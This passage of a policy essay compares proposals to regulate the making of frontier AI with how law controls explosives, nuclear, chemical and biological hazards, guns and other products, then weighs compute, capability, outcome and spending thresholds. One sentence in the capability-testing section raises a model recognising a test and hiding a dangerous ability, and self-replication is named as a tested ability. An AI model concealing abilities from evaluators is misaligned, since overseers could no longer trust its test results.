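The law also bars certain people from possessing explosives for any purpose. They include people convicted of or under indictment for a serious crime, fugitives, and unlawful users of controlled drugs, according to the general page of ATF's *Explosives Questions and Answers*. ATF checks the backgrounds of a licensed company's managers and of the employees who handle explosives. Its officers can inspect most licensed premises during business hours without a warrant. Anyone who discovers explosives missing from their stock must report it within 24 hours.

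American law is therefore more lenient than the British Act of 1875 about private making and stricter about what happens next.

### Where making begins

Much can depend on how the law defines making. For example, American target shooters use *exploding targets*, a type of *binary explosive* that comes as two separate components. Once mixed, the target explodes when a bullet hits it, so the shooter can see the hit from a distance. Neither component normally counts as an explosive by itself, so ATF does not generally regulate their sale, even when a shop sells both in one kit, and does not require anyone to report the theft of a kit (ATF's *Binary Explosives*).

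Mixing the components of an exploding target is manufacture, and the shooter then possesses an explosive. He must keep it in a proper magazine unless he is handling, using or moving it, and he cannot take it to a shooting range without a licence or permit. In practice, a shooter who has neither must carry the components to the range and mix them there. People in the groups that may not possess explosives may not have the mixture at all. A company that mixes targets for demonstrations needs a manufacturer's licence. Some states prohibit exploding targets because they can start fires.

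The line is easy to state because the danger changes sharply when the ingredients are combined. But it also means that a shop can lawfully sell a stranger all the ingredients, as long as they are not yet combined. A rule for AI that began only when a developer started a training run would likewise leave the purchase of chips and data unregulated. Legislators who want to regulate earlier steps can cover the ingredients only if the owner's purpose looks suspicious, as Harcourt did, or restrict them for everyone.

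### Bombs and ingredients

The American allowance for making explosives privately does not cover bombs. The National Firearms Act classes bombs, grenades and mines as *destructive devices*, and anyone who wants to make one must first apply to ATF, pay a tax and obtain approval. The Act also covers sets of parts intended for assembly into such a device. It excludes devices not designed as weapons, so a farmer can blast his field without this approval. A man who builds a bomb in his garage without approval commits a federal crime, even if he promises never to set it off.

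The European Union has gone furthest in restricting precursors. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, forbids members of the public to acquire, possess or use certain chemicals above set concentrations, though member states may issue licences for some of them. Businesses can still buy the chemicals for their work, but sellers must check that these customers are genuine and report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. The public can still buy many ordinary products that contain the same chemicals at lower concentrations.

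In the United States, the federal Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required high-risk sites holding such chemicals to assess their weaknesses and guard their stocks against theft and attack. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on July 28, 2023, so the Department of Homeland Security could no longer enforce the standards. Two years later Congress had still not renewed them. ATF's page on binary explosives, last updated in January 2026, still refers readers to the programme as though it were operating. The lapse removed a large part of the American controls on ingredients, which are therefore less settled than the licensing of factories.

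### What happened to the accident figures

Before the Act, 64 serious explosives accidents in England and Wales killed 129 people from 1868 to 1870, an average of 43 a year. Earl Beauchamp, who gave these figures to the Lords, did not say how many of the deaths occurred in factories.

Later figures separate deaths in manufacture from other deaths. Five people died manufacturing explosives in 1903, and the average for the decade was 6.4 a year. The inspectors wrote that the average had greatly decreased since the Act even though the industry had grown, while fatal accidents in conditions the Act did not cover appeared to be increasing (summary reproduced in Hopler (2006), in *Journal*). In 1905 explosives killed 50 people, 43 of them while using explosives or in other circumstances the Act did not control (Hopler (2007), in *Journal*). In May 1923 the Evening Post, a New Zealand newspaper,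 carried a report from London that no factory under the Act had had a fatal accident in the year, for the first time since inspection began. The report, *Accidents Avoided* (1923), also said that 52 people had died in illegal manufacture and in conditions the Act did not cover.

These numbers suggest that licensing and inspection made factories safer, but they do not prove it. The inspectors were judging their own work. Manufacturers also had better equipment and safer products by 1905 than in 1870, and they might have adopted some of these without the law. The early total also covers accidents of every kind, so it cannot be compared directly with the later factory figures.

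Both sides of the AI debate can cite the high death toll outside the factories. Most of the deaths happened where the Act did not apply, many of them during use, which people who want to regulate use can count in their favor. Those who want to regulate making can answer that deaths in use make up most of the later figures partly because factories had become so much safer. Either way, licensing the makers did not remove the need for rules on blasting.

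### Did the Act hold back British rockets?

Critics usually charge that the Act stifled British rocketry. The astronomer Patrick Moore wrote in 1976 that it had "so effectively stopped the rocket pioneers" from practical experiments while Wernher von Braun and his colleagues were hard at work in Germany. An encyclopedia article, *Explosives Act 1875*, quotes the passage. Smithsonian Magazine's *HMS Moon Rocket* reports that the Act barred members of the British Interplanetary Society, a club of space enthusiasts founded in the 1930s, from firing real rockets. If these accounts are right, a law meant to prevent accidents in gunpowder mills delayed a technology that its drafters had not considered, and a law on AI could do the same.

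The society's own bulletins give a more limited account. The police acted against a separate club, the Manchester Interplanetary Society. In March 1937 its members launched home-made rockets in front of a crowd on waste ground at Clayton Vale. The first five, made of cardboard, mostly failed. The sixth, made of aluminium, exploded and injured three people, one of whom needed hospital treatment, according to AstrotalkUK, a website on the history of spaceflight.

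Several members received summonses. One of them, Harry Turner, was charged under sections 4 and 39 with unlawfully manufacturing an explosive. The exception for experiment would probably not have protected him, because it excluded practical use and he had helped to launch a rocket. The prosecution withdrew its charge against the club's president, Eric Burgess, in June, after he was questioned for two hours and promised not to use one particular ingredient (British Interplanetary Society, 1937). The British Interplanetary Society (1938) later wrote that the summonses had "abruptly terminated" the club's activities. The accounts disagree about the dates of the hearings and the number of people hurt.

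The prosecution also discouraged others. Arthur C. Clarke, a science-fiction writer and member of the British Interplanetary Society, later wrote that building and launching rockets would only have brought in the police, as the northern experimenters had already proved (quoted in AstrotalkUK's *The British Interplanetary Society and its origins*).

So the Act did deter amateurs, but Moore claimed much more than that. Anyone with a licensed factory could make explosives under the Act, but these clubs could not afford one. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the British Interplanetary Society was broke and could have done little even without the Act. Von Braun built his large rockets for the German army. The British government could have paid for similar work at any time, because the Act did not apply to the Crown. Its choice not to build such rockets in those years was about spending and defence.

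The Manchester case also shows why legislators might want such a rule. The rocketeers meant no harm, and their secretary blamed the injuries on spectators who had crowded too close. A licensed site would have kept the spectators at a distance.

### What the comparison supports

For about 150 years, Britain has required gunpowder makers to get permission in advance, and the industry grew under the rule. This precedent answers the objection that regulating the creation of AI would break with the way free countries treat technology. But it is a precedent for a particular kind of control, in which the rules depend on how much a person makes, what it is for and whether they make it as a business, and small experiments are allowed.

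An AI law on the same pattern would require a licence only for models above a size threshold. Such a threshold is more open to Ng's objection than a limit on gunpowder, because twice as much powder does make a bigger explosion. The American test of business use would exempt hobbyists and might resemble Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies by their spending. Harcourt's approach would allow the police to arrest somebody who was fine-tuning a model to break into banks, before he had attacked any, without requiring a licence from everyone else who fine-tunes models.

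An exception for experiment like the one for explosives could cover a university group studying small AI models, but not a company training a frontier model. Explosives law can safely exempt 100 grams because that amount can do only limited damage, and the exception ends once the maker wants to use or sell the product. A frontier training run is among the largest in the world, and the developer intends to use the result, so calling the run research would not exempt it. Under either the British or the American approach, the developer would need a licence before starting.

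## Which other hazards are controlled when they are made

Most countries also control how people make nuclear, chemical and biological hazards, often more strictly than they control explosives. The law usually doesn't apply to medicines and aircraft until the maker wants to treat a patient or fly, and it hardly restricts hammers.

### Nuclear weapons and reactors

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids private citizens to make nuclear weapons and lets them build reactors only with a licence. Section 92 now bans taking part in developing a nuclear weapon, as well as manufacturing, possessing or using one. Section 101 requires a licence to manufacture, possess or use a *utilization facility*, such as a reactor, or a *production facility*, such as a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel.

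Congress regulated making before it regulated use. The notes on amendments in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* show that it added the word "use" to the licensing section in 1956, two years after passing it, and to the weapons ban only in 2004. Before then, a ban on use would have added little, because private citizens already could not lawfully make, acquire or possess an atomic bomb.

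The law also covers raw materials and reactor operators. The current text, U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act* (2025), has separate sections on acquiring, distributing and reporting *source material*, which is mainly uranium and thorium. Although building a reactor requires a licence, the people who operate it still need personal licences under section 107, according to the U.S. Code.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids most countries to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. These countries also accept *safeguards*, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and checks records of nuclear material to detect any diversion to weapons. The ban does not apply to the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967.

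*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes American arrangements under which nearly 50 countries receive fuel for light-water reactors and agree not to enrich uranium. The line between civil and military work is clear enough for most countries, though it is not perfectly sharp, since France reprocesses used fuel for its power stations.

Once a country has nuclear weapons, other countries can only try to influence how it handles them. Klyman and Piliero give the example of *permissive action links*, coded locks that prevent anyone without authority from using a nuclear weapon. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union.

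### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development and production of chemical weapons. Whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends partly on what its owner intends to use it for. Governments could not ban the manufacture of every toxic chemical, because industry depends on many of them. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water, but armies also used it as a poison gas in the First World War.

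Article II, which the OPCW, the organisation that oversees the Convention, reproduces on its website, treats toxic chemicals and their precursors as weapons unless they pass two tests. The owner must intend them for a permitted purpose, and their types and quantities must be consistent with that purpose. The permitted purposes are:

1. industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work;
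2. protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
3. military purposes that do not rely on poisoning people;
4. law enforcement, including riot control.

Lawyers call this definition the *general-purpose criterion*, which refers to the owner's purpose and not to general-purpose technology. Under it, a 20-tonne stock of chlorine is a chemical weapon if an army keeps it for filling shells, even before any are filled, but not if a waterworks keeps it to treat water. The definition also tests quantity. If the army claims that it needs the chlorine to disinfect its barracks' water, inspectors can compare the amount with the water supply instead of relying mostly on the army's word.

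The criterion also covers unlisted chemicals. The Convention's lists, called Schedules, only identify the chemicals subject to routine checks. The Novichok nerve agents were not on any Schedule in 2018, when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury, but anyone who made them to poison people was already making a chemical weapon. The members added them to Schedule 1 in 2019. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), this was the first time they had amended the lists since the Convention came into force.

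Schedule 1 is the strictest list. The criteria in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annexure on Chemicals* point to chemicals that states have already developed as weapons, close relatives of those chemicals, and precursors used in the last step of making them. Even these are not under a complete ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows production in small amounts:

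1. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes without declaring it or admitting inspectors.
2. A facility with government approval may make up to 10 kilograms a year for the same purposes.
3. One more approved facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks.
4. All other production must take place at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres.
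5. The whole country may never hold more than one tonne, or acquire more than one tonne in a year.

For every facility except the small laboratories, governments must submit a description at least 180 days before work starts and declare planned production at least 90 days before each year begins. Inspectors then visit and install monitoring instruments. Some risk remains, because a tonne of nerve agent could kill a great many people if somebody stole it.

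A legislature could write a similar definition for AI. It might forbid training a model for an unlawful purpose, or giving a model dangerous abilities that its stated purpose does not require. A company building a customer-service chatbot would struggle to justify training it to design nerve agents. But a frontier developer can truthfully claim almost every peaceful purpose at once, so a test of purpose would exclude few of its models. Regulators also have no obvious way to measure a model's abilities against its stated purpose, as they can with chlorine by weighing it.

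### Germs and toxins

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses a similar test. It forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs and toxins whose types or quantities have no peaceful justification. The article containing this ban does not mention use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already outlawed in war. Klyman and Piliero note that no global agency carries out inspections or enforces the Convention. The Soviet Union joined the Convention but secretly ran a large biological weapons programme.

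In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories to register before they possess, use or transfer listed germs and toxins, including anthrax and Ebola virus. A list like this is clear, but it can miss a newly created dangerous organism.

Much of the recent dispute concerns *gain-of-function research*, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. The worrying cases make a pathogen deadlier or easier to spread. Scientists may do this to prepare vaccines, but the organism is dangerous as soon as it exists because it could infect a laboratory worker and escape.

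American policy on this research has changed repeatedly. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that new oversight rules were due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, the White House issued an executive order that called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the rules, a deadline they missed. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a government contractor, told *Reason* (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay.

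The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, defines dangerous research by its likely results. It lists seven results, such as making an agent easier to transmit, making it resistant to treatment, or bringing back an extinct one. An experiment meets the definition if it is meant to produce one of these results, does produce one, or has a substantial risk of producing one, and if it could also have serious consequences for society.

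Federal agencies may not fund such research. If a project only might produce one of the results, an agency can fund it after an independent panel has checked that the project does not meet the definition. Scientists whose federally funded work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop and report it within 24 hours. Those who break the rules can lose their federal funding and remain ineligible for up to five years.

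This is a condition on federal money and does not make the research a crime. A company that takes no federal money can still make a more dangerous version of an unlisted pathogen without breaking the policy. The policy itself states that only a further statute could stop all such work. It also permits purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. The suspension of funding that began in May 2025 continues until they have issued that guidance and set up the new reviews.

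### Mirror bacteria

Scientists have asked for restraint over *mirror bacteria*, a biological hazard that nobody can yet make. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* explains that the viruses that normally attack bacteria could not infect it, and that important parts of the human immune system could not detect it. If it escaped, it might spread across the world.

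On December 12, 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal Science that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be dangerous (*Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024). A 299-page technical report set out their reasons, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. They thought the ability to make such organisms was at least a decade away (JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”*, 2024).

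The warning is more persuasive because the scientists who gave it had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports. One of them, Kate Adamala, had worked towards making mirror cells before she changed her mind, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists do not believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria.

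Restraint may have been easier because it has required little sacrifice so far. BBC Science Focus reports that mirror versions of some proteins seem to last longer in the body than ordinary ones and might make useful drugs. Chemists can make such molecules without a living mirror cell, so work on these drugs can continue without mirror bacteria.

The restraint is almost entirely voluntary. An article in Think Global Health argues that voluntary restraint will not be enough, because it is hard to see how anyone could stop a determined attacker once the technology became feasible. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with a code of conduct and promises by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action, possibly including rules on the technologies needed to make mirror bacteria. The American policy of July 2026 counts the creation of mirror organisms as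 dangerous research in a footnote, so federal money cannot pay for it, but private money still could.

There may be less time than the original estimate suggests. The United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus. Laboratories had already made several of its basic parts, including enzymes.

### Firearms

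American federal law lets people make most guns for their own use without a licence, but requires one to make guns for sale, according to ATF's *Questions and Answers*. Some guns are illegal to make even for personal use, including those that metal detectors cannot find. The National Firearms Act covers machine guns as well as bombs and grenades. Since 1986 federal law has also barred private citizens from possessing newly made machine guns, so they cannot lawfully make one at home.

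In the Gun Control Act of 1968, Congress concentrated on gun businesses, which must obtain licences, mark their guns with serial numbers and check buyers' backgrounds. ATF has explained that most individuals could not then afford the equipment, materials and designs needed to make reliable guns. Reinforced plastics and 3D printing have since changed this, and companies now sell kits that people can assemble at home. Many sellers treated the kits as mere parts and ignored the Act. Police forces sent the federal government about 1,600 untraceable "ghost guns" found in investigations in 2017, and more than 19,000 in 2021.

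In 2022 ATF adopted a rule that applied the Act to kits that people could readily turn into working guns, and to some unfinished *frames* and *receivers*, the parts that house a gun's firing mechanism. Manufacturers and hobbyists sued, but in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule against their challenge by seven votes to two.

The Act defines a firearm to include a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a bullet. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, applied this wording to a kit called "Buy Build Shoot". Somebody who had never seen the kit made a working pistol from it in 21 minutes with common tools. The Act expressly counts a starting pistol for races as a weapon, although an amateur can take up to an hour to convert one to fire bullets. Gorsuch concluded that a kit requiring no more work must also count.

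The decision is narrow. The challengers had argued that the Act could never apply to a kit or an unfinished frame, so the U.S. Supreme Court needed only one clear example of each to reject their argument. It accepted that some kits may be too incomplete for the Act to cover and left those for later cases. Under the ruling, the duties fall on the businesses that make and sell kits, and a customer still needs no federal licence to assemble one for personal use.

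Federal law is stricter about gun kits than about kits for exploding targets because the Gun Control Act covers items that can readily be converted into working guns. Legislators who regulate the making of AI models will need similar wording if they want to cover a model that lacks a dangerous ability but could gain it through a few hours of fine-tuning.

### Medicines, vehicles and tools

For many products, the law allows people to make the first one and regulates what happens next. In the United States, a chemist can usually make a new compound without the drug regulator's permission. Before testing it on people, a company must submit its plans to the regulator and wait 30 days for any objections. The company needs separate approval to sell the drug, and its factories must meet manufacturing standards.

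Similarly, under federal law an amateur can build an aeroplane but cannot fly it until the aviation regulator has issued a certificate. A large manufacturer also needs approval of its design before it can deliver ordinary airliners.

American carmakers certify for themselves that the cars they build for sale meet federal safety standards. They do not need the government's approval for each new model, but the regulator can order a recall if a car proves defective. The European Union requires approval of each type of vehicle before sale. In both places, drivers also need a licence.

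Hammers and kitchen knives come close to Perault's picture of a technology whose making the law does not regulate. General product-safety law applies to companies that sell them, but nobody needs permission to make one. British law instead forbids shops to sell kitchen knives to children and makes it a crime to carry one in public without a good reason.

The table gives the American rules for private makers, including those based on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

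| Hazard | Rule on making | Main exception, gap or later control |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | Ban | Governments that already have weapons |
| Nuclear reactor | Licence | Personal licences for operators |
| Nerve agent | Ban above small allowances | Under 100 grams a year for research, without inspection |
| Listed germ or toxin | Registration before possession | Dangerous agents missing from the list |
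| More dangerous version of a pathogen | No federal funding | Privately funded work on unlisted agents |
| Mirror bacterium | No federal funding; scientists' voluntary restraint | Privately funded work |
| Industrial explosive | Licence for businesses | Private, non-business use |
| Machine gun | Ban for private citizens | Licensed makers that supply the government |
| Ordinary gun | Licence to make for sale | Making for personal use |
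| New medicine | None for the first batch in a laboratory | Clearance before human trials and before sale |
| Aircraft | None for the first one built | Certificate before flight |
| Car | Safety standards, certified by the maker | Recalls; licences for drivers |
| Hammer or kitchen knife | None | Criminal law on misuse |

### What goes with control of making

Six features are common among the hazards that the law controls when people make them:

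1. one item can do very great harm;
2. the making is itself dangerous;
3. the thing has few lawful uses;
4. the threat of punishment does not deter some of its likely users;
5. few people or companies can make it;
6. makers need inputs that officials can trace.

There is more reason to control a technology when it is made if it can cause great harm, is dangerous to make, has few lawful uses or has users who are hard to deter. Such control is practical when there are few makers and the inputs can be traced. Nuclear weapons have all six features, while kitchen knives have at most one, which is that the threat of prison does not deter some attackers.

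Several hazards do not fit the pattern so well. Flick knives are no deadlier than kitchen knives, yet since 1959 Britain has banned making them for sale or other commercial supply. They have few lawful uses, so the ban inconveniences hardly anyone. Nuclear reactors supply electricity to millions of people, but the government controls their construction because an accident could be so serious. These cases suggest that the number of lawful uses affects how severe the rule is. Legislators tend to license a dangerous thing instead of banning it when it is also very useful, as reactors and industrial explosives are.

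Car crashes kill roughly 40,000 people a year in the United States. Carmakers are few and easy to find, yet none needs permission to build a prototype. Each crash kills only a few people, and a recall can correct a fault before it causes many more crashes. Whether a product is controlled when it is made therefore seems to depend more on the harm one item can do than on the total harm.

Unlicensed manufacture of methamphetamine is a serious crime in the United States and many other countries, even though a dose mainly endangers the person who takes it and many people can make the drug at home. Legislators evidently ban the manufacture of some hazards even when many people can make them. The persistence of the illegal drug trade suggests that such bans work less well when there are many makers.

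Privately funded pathogen research is an exception of the opposite kind. An altered pathogen could kill millions, making one is dangerous, and few laboratories have the skill, but federal law requires no general permission for the research. Officials might find the inputs hard to trace, since a scientist can grow a large culture from a tiny sample. Congress may also have been slow to act. These features help to explain why people want control over making, but a legislature may ignore them.

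A government also cannot license makers outside its authority, but rival states have been able to agree on rules of conduct. Klyman and Piliero point to the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres but not the building of warships. In 2015 the American and Chinese presidents promised not to use cyberattacks to steal intellectual property, although neither country could stop the other from developing the ability to do so.

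About a dozen hazards are too few to show how much each feature matters, especially because the features often occur together. Other examples might also produce a somewhat different list.

### Which features frontier AI has

Between them, people who want to regulate the creation of AI say it has five of the six features, all except having few lawful uses. As they describe it, frontier AI is most like a nuclear reactor, and the law would usually require a licence.

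Howard and Ng describe frontier AI as closer to a motor or a computer than to the hazards that are controlled when they are made. If they are right, the main reasons for controlling manufacture don't apply to frontier AI, and rules on deployment would resemble the certificate that an aircraft needs before it flies.

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different groups. Klyman and Piliero call AI development diffuse and report that companies built 51 notable models in 2023, while governments built two. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. A licence limited to frontier models requires only that the number of frontier companies stay small. But Klyman and Piliero also note that many models just one generation behind are free to download, so people who could never have trained such a model soon have one.

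Klyman and Piliero would focus on regulating conduct, and they doubt that governments can lock down AI development. But they accept that a regime could limit who builds the most advanced models. They also want developers of advanced commercial systems to assess the risks in secure facilities before deployment, much as scientists do for dangerous biological research.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could cite mirror bacteria as a precedent, because scientists called for restraint at least a decade before anyone was likely to make them. For the comparison to hold, supporters would have to show that less powerful AI could provide most of the benefits of superintelligence, as mirror molecules might without mirror bacteria. They would also need more cooperation from the likely makers, since Adamala gave up her own work towards mirror cells but Amodei rejects even a pause in AI development.

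## Whether the danger can be identified when the thing is made

Biologists could describe a mirror bacterium exactly before anyone could make one, so they knew what they were asking one another not to make. Explosives regulators have a similar advantage, because a laboratory can measure the danger of an explosive from a sample. In one test, a technician drops a weight on a few grains from different heights to find how hard a blow sets them off. Another batch made to the same recipe will behave in much the same way.

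An inspector usually knows enough about an explosive to limit quantities and distances before a factory opens, but people have made mistakes even with chemicals. In 1921 workers at Oppau in Germany used small charges to loosen a hardened pile of fertiliser, as they had done thousands of times before. The pile exploded and killed more than 500 people.

A developer can't test an AI model until at least part of its training run is over, and the model may develop abilities that nobody planned. Testers can find only the abilities they think to look for. What a model can do also depends on the tools and safeguards around it. Ansari (2026) writes in *Beyond Training* that a model with modest abilities of its own can become a powerful agent once somebody gives it tools, lasting memory and the chance to act repeatedly.

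People who want to regulate only use conclude that the law should apply only once somebody uses the model. Their opponents reply that a rough estimate of the danger is enough for some kinds of rules.

### Four ways to define what the law covers

The Explosives Act 1875 listed known explosives, including gunpowder, nitroglycerine and dynamite. It then added every other substance used or made "with a view to produce a practical effect by explosion" or a pyrotechnic effect. The Act therefore covered explosives not yet invented, and an inventor could tell it applied to him because he knew what effect he wanted.

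This definition missed substances that could explode but were made for other purposes. Section 104 let the government declare such a substance an explosive if it was specially dangerous, and officials used this power for compressed acetylene, a gas burned in lamps.

An AI law could likewise cover anyone who sets out to build a superintelligence. Companies that announce this aim would be easy to identify, but they could stop announcing it. Most proposals therefore define what they cover in one of four other ways.

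| Definition | What an official would check | When the answer is known | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | How many operations the training uses | Roughly before training, exactly at the end | The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Tested capability | How the model performs in tests | After some or all of the training | AI companies' own safety frameworks |
| Outcome | Whether the system could cause a particular disaster | Perhaps only after the disaster | A ban on any AI that could cause human extinction |
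| Developer | How much the company spends | Before training | Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test |

Regulators have tended to identify dangerous AI models by compute, while developers' own rules use tested capability, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Under the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a model that reaches a set level of capability needs stronger security and safeguards. A test based on spending can miss a small company with a dangerous model and burden a large company whose models are harmless.

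### Training compute

Toner and Fist, who ran expert workshops on frontier AI in the summer of 2023, give three reasons why training compute appeals to regulators. More compute usually makes a given type of model more capable, compute is fairly easy to measure, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

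A compute threshold can cover a very large model that turns out to be harmless and miss a smaller, specialised model that is dangerous. Toner and Fist suggest that an advanced successor to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could be such a dangerous model.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and the compute needed for it falls to a third each year. After three years, a developer could build a model with that ability using 27 times less compute, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the original run cost $100 million, the later one would cost less than $4 million, even if chips had become no cheaper.

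The threefold rate is an older estimate, based on data from 2012 to 2023. Two studies from December 2025 suggest a faster fall, though both are very uncertain.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 sets of test questions. They assumed that C = k log F + b, where C is a model's ability, F is its training compute, k measures how much ability rises with extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the developer's methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach the same C falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their central figures, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, give a factor of about 6.

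The result is very sensitive to k, which could be estimated from only three families of Meta's models. The range therefore runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. For only the models with the most efficient methods at each date, the central estimate rises to about 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

The other study, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. For each level of ability, the researcher drew a trend line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. In the median trend, the compute needed fell 16-fold each year. An average weighted by the researcher's own judgement gave 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, the researcher expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 percent chance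 of a figure between 2 and 200.

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of 10-fold and an 80 percent range of 2- to 50-fold. The table applies these rates to the ability that first needed 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Compute needed after three years | Time until it drops below 10²⁵ FLOP |
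|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's and MIRI's 80 percent ranges | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3 years 4 months |
| 3-fold | Older estimate | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2 years 1 month |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 4.6 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.0 × 10²³ | 12 months |
| 20-fold | MIRI's expectation | 1.3 × 10²² | 9 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

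There are good reasons to doubt the highest rates. Epoch AI notes that developers may tune their models to well-known tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Some savings appear mainly in large training runs. In one comparison, a newer design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one in a small run, and 26 times less in a run 30 times as large. If this pattern continues at larger sizes, small developers gain less than the average rates suggest. All these estimates are based on general test scores, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability, such as hacking, might fall faster or more slowly.

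Whether a legislature should raise or lower its threshold over time depends on what the law is for. Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings of "frontier" models: those at or beyond the current state of the art, and those above a fixed level of risk. A threshold meant to follow the state of the art has to rise as developers use more compute, or it will start to catch ordinary models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes a threshold of this kind. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a threshold meant to catch a fixed danger has to fall, because the dangerous ability takes less and less compute to produce, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes.

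Developers can also stay under a compute threshold without waiting for better methods. Ansari gives a hypothetical example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers at once, but only 10²⁴ if it can reason at length or make many attempts. Developers can also use *distillation*, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 percent of the compute. In such a case, a threshold might cover the larger model but not the smaller one.

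*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Hooker calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Ansari still thinks they are useful for deciding which models to examine, as long as other rules apply after training. An article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) treats compute thresholds as a possible case of "governance misspecification", where a rule's wording doesn't match its purpose.

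### Tested capability

A law could instead cover any model, large or small, that passes a test for a dangerous ability, such as copying itself to other computers without help. Large models that lacked the ability would be exempt.

This definition covers too few models if the test misses the ability, or if a model recognises the test and hides the ability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects tests as the main trigger for a pause in AI development because they may not reveal unknown risks. It proposes using them to correct the compute threshold. If tests showed that models trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP had the dangerous ability in the example above, the regulator would lower the threshold to cover them.

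A capability test is too broad when the ability it covers has mostly harmless uses. A model that finds flaws in software can help people repair the software as well as attack it.

The test also comes too late for a ban on making, because a developer might learn from the result that it had already broken the law. That would give it a strong reason not to run the test. The American policy on pathogen research avoids this problem by requiring scientists to stop and report when their work turns out to be unexpectedly dangerous. An AI law could do the same and punish only developers who carried on or hid the result.

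### The outcome to be prevented

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Some campaigners who want to ban it would instead define it by the disaster they fear. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* gives a typical definition of this kind, which covers anything AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer objects that such a rule could take effect only after the harm, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

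This is slightly overstated, since the definition covers systems that could cause extinction as well as any that did. But people need to know beforehand what a ban forbids, and a developer planning a training run could not tell whether this one applied. No accepted test shows whether a system could wipe out humanity, and experts such as Hubinger and Ng disagree enormously about the risk. A judge might apply the ban to every advanced model if they shared Hubinger's view, or to none if they shared Ng's. Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill has the same problem because it defines superintelligence by the capacity to disempower humanity.

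An earlier blog post, *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), asked whether vague definitions are much of a problem, since the law uses them all the time. Murder, for example, depends on what the killer intended. The lawyer answers that society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial, and that the threat of prison keeps most people far from anything that might count as murder. The lawyer also expects an AGI ban to rely on fines, as the EU's AI Act does, and companies to treat these as a cost of business. But legislators do not have to follow the EU, and the Sanders–Casar bill includes criminal penalties.

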